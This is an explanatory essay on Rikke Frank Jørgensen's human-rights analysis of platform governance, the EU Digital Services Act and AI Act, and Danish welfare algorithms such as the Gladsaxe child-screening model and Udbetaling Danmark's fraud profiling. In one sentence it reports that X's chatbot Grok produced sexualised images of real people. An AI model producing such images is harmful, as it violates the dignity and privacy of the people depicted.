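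### Does law written for states fit companies?

Some critics of Kaye's proposal share its aim of restraining the companies. Article 19 requires a restriction on speech to have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary for that aim. In *Neutral Governance*, a paper for the academic network GigaNet, Dvoskin Dannecker argues that the first two requirements lose most of their force when a company applies them. Only a body with authority to make law, such as a parliament, can satisfy the first requirement. Companies have no such body, so the proposal's supporters ask only that the rules be clear.

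The legitimate aims in Article 19 include national security and public health. *But Facebook's Not a Country* (Benesch, 2020) noted that a company has no national security to protect. If companies may choose other aims, almost any rule will meet this requirement. When Dvoskin Dannecker wrote, Facebook's Oversight Board had found a legitimate aim behind the company's rules in every case, including one about its very broad ban on adult nudity.

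Dvoskin Dannecker also cites evelyn douek (2021) among the scholars who worry that human rights law is too vague and contradictory to guide companies. Kaye, for instance, considers bans on Holocaust denial incompatible with free expression but allows exceptions that are hard to predict. Dvoskin Dannecker's deeper concern is that treating political disagreements about what speech to allow as questions of neutral law gives power to experts at the expense of democratic argument.

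Benesch responds by reinterpreting the treaty provisions for companies. Jørgensen prefers legislation, which avoids part of the problem because a parliament has authority to make law and voters can replace its members. But the problem returns if the legislation simply tells companies to weigh rights themselves. Human rights standards are most useful here for procedure, because a platform can give reasons and hear appeals without an agreed worldwide definition of hate speech.

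Companies also have freedoms of their own. Callamard cites a 2016 American court ruling that the First Amendment protects Google's decisions about search results "whether they are fair or unfair". European courts have been more willing to hear such disputes. After Facebook suspended a French teacher for posting Courbet's nude *L'Origine du monde*, the company argued that only a Californian court could hear the case, but a Paris appeal court disagreed.

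Land would count a company's commercial interests and its users' preferences among the "rights of others" that can justify limits on speech under Article 19. This seems reasonable for a knitting forum that deletes political arguments but less convincing for a service people cannot avoid, which is why Land asks more of dominant platforms. A legislature can also regulate how a platform makes decisions while leaving most of its rules alone, as the EU has largely done.

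### The Digital Services Act

In January 2021 Twitter banned Donald Trump. The next month, Jørgensen (2021), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Social Media Platforms*, called the response to tech giants "the regulatory challenge of our time". The EU adopted its main answer, the Digital Services Act, in 2022.

If Facebook deletes a user's post today, the Act requires it to explain whether it considers the post illegal or in breach of its own terms. Facebook must also give reasons if it only makes the post harder to find, a practice known as shadow banning. The user can complain to Facebook and then to a certified independent body, whose decision does not bind the company. They can still go to court.

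Only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must carry out the yearly risk assessments, which also cover illegal content, elections and children. These platforms must reduce the risks they find and offer at least one way of ordering posts that does not rely on profiling the user. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Jørgensen welcomed most of this in 2023, especially the complaint rights and the duty to consider users' rights when removing posts, but saw several gaps:

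- Platforms would keep their old incentive to delete lawful posts as a precaution.
- Companies would still make difficult legal judgments, often with algorithms whose reasons nobody can reconstruct.
- The Act did not specify how platforms should carry out their risk assessments, and regulators might lack human rights expertise.
- The duty to assess risks did not cover smaller platforms, although the UNGPs apply to companies of every size.

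The Danish Institute for Human Rights had proposed an independent board, chaired by a judge, to review important cases in Denmark. The Act's complaint bodies meet part of that need. Jørgensen argued that these bodies should base their decisions on human rights and that platforms should follow the decisions even though they do not have to.

In *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance*, Del Campo, Zara and Alvarez-Ugarte (2025) argue that the Act itself could become a powerful tool for censorship, and that its focus on managing risks sidelines rights. A right gives a person a claim, but a company and its regulator manage risks between them. Lawyers make a related criticism of the EU's AI Act, which also leaves much of the weighing of rights to the organisations it regulates.

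The Act offers some protection against this, since it does not itself define illegal speech and it forbids any general duty to monitor users. But the risk assessments also cover effects on public debate, a phrase broad enough that an official could use it to press a platform about lawful posts. Del Campo and colleagues suggest narrowing the listed risks, interpreting them in line with human rights standards, making regulators more transparent, and treating the state as a possible source of risk. These changes would fit Jørgensen's approach well, because the aim is still to protect people through binding rules.

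Enforcement has so far provided little evidence about whether the fear of censorship is justified. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for a misleading blue tick for paying users, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. None of these violations concerned which opinions X allowed. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's chatbot Grok after it produced sexualised images of real people. Meta's promise to simplify complaints suggests that the complaint rights have begun to change how a large platform works. Fining a company for violating users' free expression would be harder, because the Commission would have to show that the company had weighed rights wrongly.

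### The advertising business model

Jørgensen considers the way platforms earn money the problem that cuts across all the others, and describes social media as primarily advertising and profiling platforms. Users give their data in exchange for the service, so the companies want them to stay as long as possible. This affects privacy directly, and it also affects what people read, since algorithms that reward attention can favour divisive posts over careful analysis. The Cambridge Analytica case showed how political campaigners might use the same data to target voters.

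Consent is supposed to give users control over this data collection. Jørgensen objects that leaving is difficult and that hardly anyone can follow how dozens of connected services combine data over the years. Under the GDPR, a company must have a clear purpose for collecting data and collect only what it needs for that purpose, whatever a user has agreed to. But Jørgensen writes that effective protection against social media's data harvesting was still missing despite the GDPR.

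The Digital Services Act leaves most data collection to other laws, though it bans advertising based on profiles of children or on sensitive data such as religion. The Danish government's expert group on big tech, which Jørgensen had joined, wanted to go further. Its *Democratic Control over Big Tech Business Models* (2023) called for limits on data harvesting, clearer choices for users, restrictions on features that keep people on a service, and more effective control of the companies' power to predict behaviour. The government decided to follow all 13 recommendations, according to the Danish business ministry (Erhvervsministeriet, 2024).

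Users would still need complaint rights if platforms changed their business model, because a platform funded by subscriptions could still delete lawful posts or treat users unfairly. European enforcement now covers platform design, which the expert group focused on. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and personalised recommendations broke the Digital Services Act because they were addictive.

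The EU has also used the Digital Markets Act, its competition rules for the largest companies, which forbids them to combine personal data from different services unless users freely consent. Meta had offered Europeans a choice between personalised advertising and a paid version without advertisements. In April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million because users had no free option that relied on less of their data. Meta then agreed to offer one from January 2026. Users can now limit the data used to choose the advertisements they see, but they must still make that choice themselves, on a screen that Meta designs.

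## Algorithms in the Danish welfare state and the assessment of AI, 2018–2026

In a paper that appeared online in 2021, Jørgensen turned from companies to public authorities and asked how their use of data changes citizens' rights and power. Facebook users who dislike what the company does with data can close their accounts, despite the drawbacks, but people who live on a state pension or housing benefit cannot leave the state in the same way. The paper uses Denmark as an example of the digital welfare state, in which authorities rely on digital systems to provide services and to check who receives them.

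Since the 1960s, Danish authorities have filed data about residents under a personal number, which makes registers easy to link. Jørgensen examined the government's digital strategies, especially its 2019 strategy for AI. She also examined a municipality's model for finding vulnerable children and the national benefits agency's system for detecting fraud and error.

### Gladsaxe's model for finding vulnerable children

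Gladsaxe is a municipality of about 70,000 people near Copenhagen. In 2016 its staff noticed that they often identified children in difficulty only when the children were eight to twelve, although separate departments had seen signs earlier. They wanted to connect those signs while the children were still young. In *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* ("Why the Gladsaxe model failed"), Kristensen (2022) reconstructed the project from municipal documents and 13 interviews with local politicians, managers and specialists.

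The project team chose 44 possible risk indicators for children up to age six, such as support from the educational psychology service. They planned to train a model on data about every child of that age in Gladsaxe, comparing those already known to be vulnerable with the rest. The model was a decision tree, which divides children into groups by one indicator after another and calculates a percentage risk for each group. The team preferred this method because people can follow its intermediate steps.

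A specialist would have reviewed the data and could then delete the case or ask the family for consent to open one. If the parents refused, the municipality would have deleted the case. Staff and parents would therefore have made the decisions about help, but parents would have had no say in whether the municipality screened their child.

The press described a cruder system. Alfter (2020), in *Denmark*, a survey for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, lists point values that a Danish journalist had reported in 2018: 3,000 for a parent's mental illness, 1,000 for a missed medical appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dental appointment. If a mother with a mental illness lost her job and forgot to take her child to the dentist, her family would score 3,800 points. A missed doctor's appointment would raise the score to 4,800. Alfter gives no threshold, so we cannot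 tell whether anyone would have contacted her.

Kristensen writes that the media were wrong and the model was never a points system, because the algorithm was meant to identify from the data which combinations of indicators mattered. The media's account and Kristensen's may describe different stages of the model. The municipality's 2017 application already outlined a preliminary procedure, and its director for children and culture told Kristensen that the model changed along the way. Under either design, Gladsaxe would have screened families who had not asked for anything.

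The municipality needed an exemption from existing law to combine data across departments. A ministry refused it in December 2017 but promised to look for a general legal basis. In March 2018 the government cited the project in its "ghetto" plan for deprived neighbourhoods and intended to extend the model nationwide, according to the previous year's survey, *Denmark* (Alfter, 2019). National newspapers and many commentators attacked the idea as surveillance.

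Work continued until December 2018, when thieves stole four computers from the town hall, one of which held about 20,000 personal numbers. The theft had no direct connection with the model, but a governing party withdrew its support within two weeks, and in January 2019 the municipality suspended the project before the model was finished. Alfter's 2020 account also mentions a refusal by the data protection authorities, which Kristensen's timeline does not include.

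The municipality had serious arguments for using the algorithm. Its former chief executive spoke of a "double ethics" (translated from the Danish), meaning that leaving data unused when a child might be suffering is also an ethical choice. The director for children and culture said that a small support team had already approached several hundred families without the algorithm, and that none had turned the team down. One councillor, however, worried that parents would avoid the health visitor if they feared she was recording data about them. Kristensen interviewed no parents, so the disagreement rests on officials' expectations of how parents would react.

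Researchers at Aarhus University and VIA University College later developed a narrower tool. Aarhus University's *Forvaltningsretlig legalitetskontrol* (2022) describes the tool, a statistical model that helps social workers assess reports about children by estimating the probability that a child is not thriving. Critics compared it to Gladsaxe's model. The newer tool is less intrusive in one important way, because somebody must first have reported a concern about the child.

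### Udbetaling Danmark's search for fraud and error

Udbetaling Danmark ("Payout Denmark") has paid out pensions, housing benefits, child allowances and other benefits since 2012. ATP, a pension company, administers them on its behalf. Udbetaling Danmark's system is in use, unlike Gladsaxe's model.

According to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), a Joint Data Unit links registers on where people live, their citizenship and place of birth, family, housing, work, income, tax, health and education. The data also cover family and household members. Statistical models then search the data for patterns associated with fraud or mistakes and produce a list of people for further investigation. The agency reportedly used about 60 such models in 2019.

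*In a quest to optimize welfare management, Denmark built a surveillance behemoth* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) gives the example of a check the unit used to find women whose relatives' companies had employed them just long enough to qualify for maternity pay. Such a job could be fictitious, but it could equally be a real job in a family business, and the agency did not disclose how many innocent people the check picked out.

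The authorities defend the checks as a way to protect public money. In 2017 and 2018, the agency and the municipalities found about half a billion kroner (€70 million) in incorrect payments. That figure includes honest mistakes and future payments that the checks prevented, and it is unclear how much money was recovered.

The think tank Justitia questioned in 2019 whether the surveillance was proportionate. By its count, which Alfter reports, the agency screened 2.7 million recipients, some more than once, and stopped, changed or reclaimed payments in 705 cases in 2017 and 1,094 in 2018. That is well under one in a thousand. The agency therefore processed data about a very large number of people who had done nothing wrong, although the checks may also have deterred some false claims.

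In early 2019 one of them, a man who received no benefits, discovered that the agency held a great deal of information about him, and he complained. The Danish data protection authority ruled that the blanket collection of data on recipients' relatives broke the GDPR. The agency at first refused to comply, arguing that fraud control made the collection necessary and proportionate. In March 2020, after the authority reopened the case, the agency said it had deleted the data. The ruling concerned only housing benefits.

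Birgitte Arent Eiriksson, who wrote Justitia's report, became a member of the Danish Data Ethics Council, the government advisory body that Jørgensen later joined. She led its working group on how authorities link personal data. The group set out to produce a practical tool to help authorities consider ethics before linking data. The council can advise an authority, but the data protection authority could order the agency to delete records.

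Amnesty International's investigation went further than the earlier criticism, concluding that people had to give up privacy to receive social security and that models looking for "unusual" households or foreign ties risked discriminating against migrants and minorities. Amnesty also argued that the system functioned as social scoring, which the EU's AI Act bans. Social scoring roughly means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did.

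The agency rejected the charge of social scoring without explaining why, according to Computer Weekly. It gave Amnesty redacted documents but reportedly refused a joint audit and full access to the code and data. According to *How We Did It*, an account of the investigation on the investigative journalism site GIJN, the Danish authorities disputed specific findings. Without the audit, Amnesty could show which data the models used and why they might discriminate, but could not measure how often they wrongly flagged people in one group compared with another. The agency could settle much of the dispute by allowing an independent test.

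In June 2026 Amnesty called for a ban on AI risk profiling (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026). Jørgensen's proposals have focused on the conditions under which authorities may use such systems.

### Surveillance capitalism in the public sector

Jørgensen interprets both systems through "surveillance capitalism", Zuboff's term for profiting from predictions of people's behaviour, and argues that the state has adopted the method. A welfare authority that links registers gathers large amounts of data and sorts people by what it predicts they will do, as a platform does. The authority can also stop someone's income or intervene in a family.

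Jørgensen warns in the conclusion, reproduced in DataEthics.eu's *Risky Datafication in the State of Denmark*, that this could lead to "a public sector version of surveillance capitalism" unless politicians deliberately choose otherwise. The paper calls the danger a "digital technocracy", in which the administration treats citizens as data points rather than as individuals with rights. For example, a caseworker might see a risk percentage before hearing from the parent.

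The comparison fits Gladsaxe's method better than its motive, because the municipality wanted to help children it had previously missed and did not plan to sell its predictions. Danish politicians could also stop the project, and did. The model never went into use, so it shows what officials wanted to do but is not evidence of harm to families. Udbetaling Danmark is the stronger example because it collected data about people who were neither recipients nor suspects, and stopped only after a regulator insisted.

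Jørgensen cites a 2020 ruling by a court in The Hague that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. The court accepted that a state may use new technology against fraud, but held that this law did not strike a fair balance and that the system was too opaque.

Küçüksu and Olsen describe a different problem in Denmark, where public authorities have no clear general legal basis for using AI on personal data, only scattered provisions for particular purposes. This uncertainty and critical statements from the data protection authority have contributed to what they call a digital graveyard (translated from the Danish). Clearer legislation could address both their complaint and Jørgensen's if it also set limits.

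### From assessing laws to assessing systems

In an interview about the 2019 book, Jørgensen told APCNews, the news service of the Association for Progressive Communications, that laws and policies relying on automated decisions should go through a human rights impact assessment. Jørgensen also called the public sector's growing use of technology a crucial area for campaigners, because everyone depends on the state for basic rights.

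The Danish Institute for Human Rights then set out what an assessment of an individual system should contain. *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler* ("When algorithms handle cases"; Akhtar, Thomsen and colleagues, 2021), a report that Jørgensen co-edited and contributed to, recommended an assessment early in the decision to use a profiling model and at intervals afterwards. The authority would have to identify its legal basis, justify the model and consider alternatives. It would also examine the risk of unlawful decisions and discrimination, check that it used no more data than necessary, and explain who would supervise the model.

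These requirements would apply even if the model only advised a caseworker. Akhtar and colleagues were concerned that automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's output too much weight, could turn advice into a decision in practice. They also proposed a public register of all profiling models aimed at citizens, with at least extracts of the assessments. The data protection authority set up a project group on AI in 2022 to follow up on several of the recommendations, according to Datatilsynet's *Nyhedsbrev 12.05.22* (2022).

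In the interview, Jørgensen's demand applied to when politicians write a law. The report's recommendation applied later, when an authority chooses a system. The EU made a similar assessment compulsory in its AI Act of 2024.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency about others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. Some deployers (the Act's term for users of AI systems) must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for high-risk systems. They are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. High-risk systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

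Udbetaling Danmark's models probably qualify as high-risk, because the Act lists systems that authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it only prepares a human decision. It is less clear whether Gladsaxe's model qualifies, because the list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public services but does not mention screening for vulnerable children.

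As an illustration, suppose that Gladsaxe's model does count as high-risk and that the municipality wants to start using it in 2028. Before the first use, it would have to describe:

1. **The process.** The family department receives a list of flagged children aged up to six, and a specialist reviews each case before contacting the parents.
2. **The period and frequency of use.** The municipality might run the model once a month for two years.
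3. **The people affected.** These include every child in the age group and their parents, not only those whom the model flags.
4. **The specific risks of harm.** The model might wrongly cast suspicion on parents, flag poor families more often because authorities hold more data about them, or frighten people away from the health visitor.
5. **Human oversight.** Trained staff need enough time and information to reject a flag.
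6. **The response if harm occurs.** The municipality has to say who can stop the model and how parents can complain.

The municipality could build on the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires, and on information from the developer. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but would not need its approval to begin. Public authorities must also register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the FRIA. This partly meets the Danish Institute's demand for a public register.

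The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change them. The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025, so Amnesty's accusation against Udbetaling Danmark does not depend on the later dates.

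The Act's highest fine, €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, is for banned practices. Breaches of most other duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3%. The FRIA is not among the duties listed in that lower tier, so each member state has to set the penalty for skipping it. Member states also decide how far they can fine their own public authorities. A municipality that neglects its FRIA may therefore face a penalty much smaller than these maximums.

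### Who weighs the rights?

Jørgensen and Anja Møller Pedersen, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, examined this arrangement in a 2026 Danish article. They welcome the FRIA because it legally requires something that companies are only expected to do under the UNGPs. It also covers the whole range of rights, while the GDPR focuses on personal data.

But Jørgensen and Pedersen see a paradox, because the EU has tried to protect rights in a way that reduces democratic control over how they are protected. A legislature normally decides how to balance, say, a child's safety against a family's privacy, and voters can hold it to account. The AI Act instead obliges the organisation that uses a system to identify and manage the risks to rights. Even if a municipality or company were as competent as a parliament, they argue, its decision would have less democratic legitimacy.

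Data protection law already provides an example of this. In Aarhus University's *Konsekvensanalyse vedr. databeskyttelse* (2022), the two institutions behind the later child welfare tool listed unlawful discrimination among its most important risks. They judged that their safeguards would reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and concluded that they did not need to consult the data protection authority. They may well have been right, but they were deciding how much risk was acceptable for a tool they wanted to build.

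The paradox is only partial. A FRIA does not give an authority permission to use a system, and a municipality still needs a basis in national law, which Gladsaxe failed to obtain. Legislators also did some of the weighing when they banned social scoring and chose which systems were high-risk. The problem is greatest when a national law gives an authority wide powers over data, as Danish law does for Udbetaling Danmark, and lets it decide how far to use them. For a private company, the FRIA usually adds a duty where little was required before.

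Jørgensen and Pedersen conclude that effective supervision is essential, and that citizens must be able to use their rights to an explanation and to complain. Using these rights is hard, because someone flagged by a model may not know the model exists, and even an official may struggle to explain a system that a private company built.

### Developers and the companies behind AI

Developers do not have to carry out a FRIA, but Jørgensen and Pedersen believe that it gives developers a strong incentive to respect rights too, because an authority that must document the risks will prefer a supplier that can help it do so. This assumes that the authority has enough bargaining power to demand the information.

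The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations tend to have fewer resources and are often badly placed to identify risks. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator, and for responsibility to fall on those best able to prevent harm.

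The finding weakens the argument about incentives but does not refute it, because Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In the EU, developers of high-risk systems have their own duties, including risk management, technical documentation and instructions for users. These duties are likely to put more pressure on a large company than a municipality's questions would. Confidentiality can still limit outside scrutiny. According to Amnesty International UK, NNIT, an IT company that works for Udbetaling Danmark and ATP, cited confidentiality when Amnesty asked about its contracts and disclosed nothing about any human rights due diligence.

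Jørgensen and Pedersen are also concerned about the largest AI companies' influence on public debate. These companies' systems filter search results, moderate news and help determine which voices people hear. Jørgensen and Pedersen write that this gives the companies decisive influence on "the truth" (translated from the Danish). This concern extends Jørgensen's criticism of platforms to AI.

On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. It calls for human rights due diligence and impact assessment by states and businesses, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. The resolution passed without a vote and is not binding.
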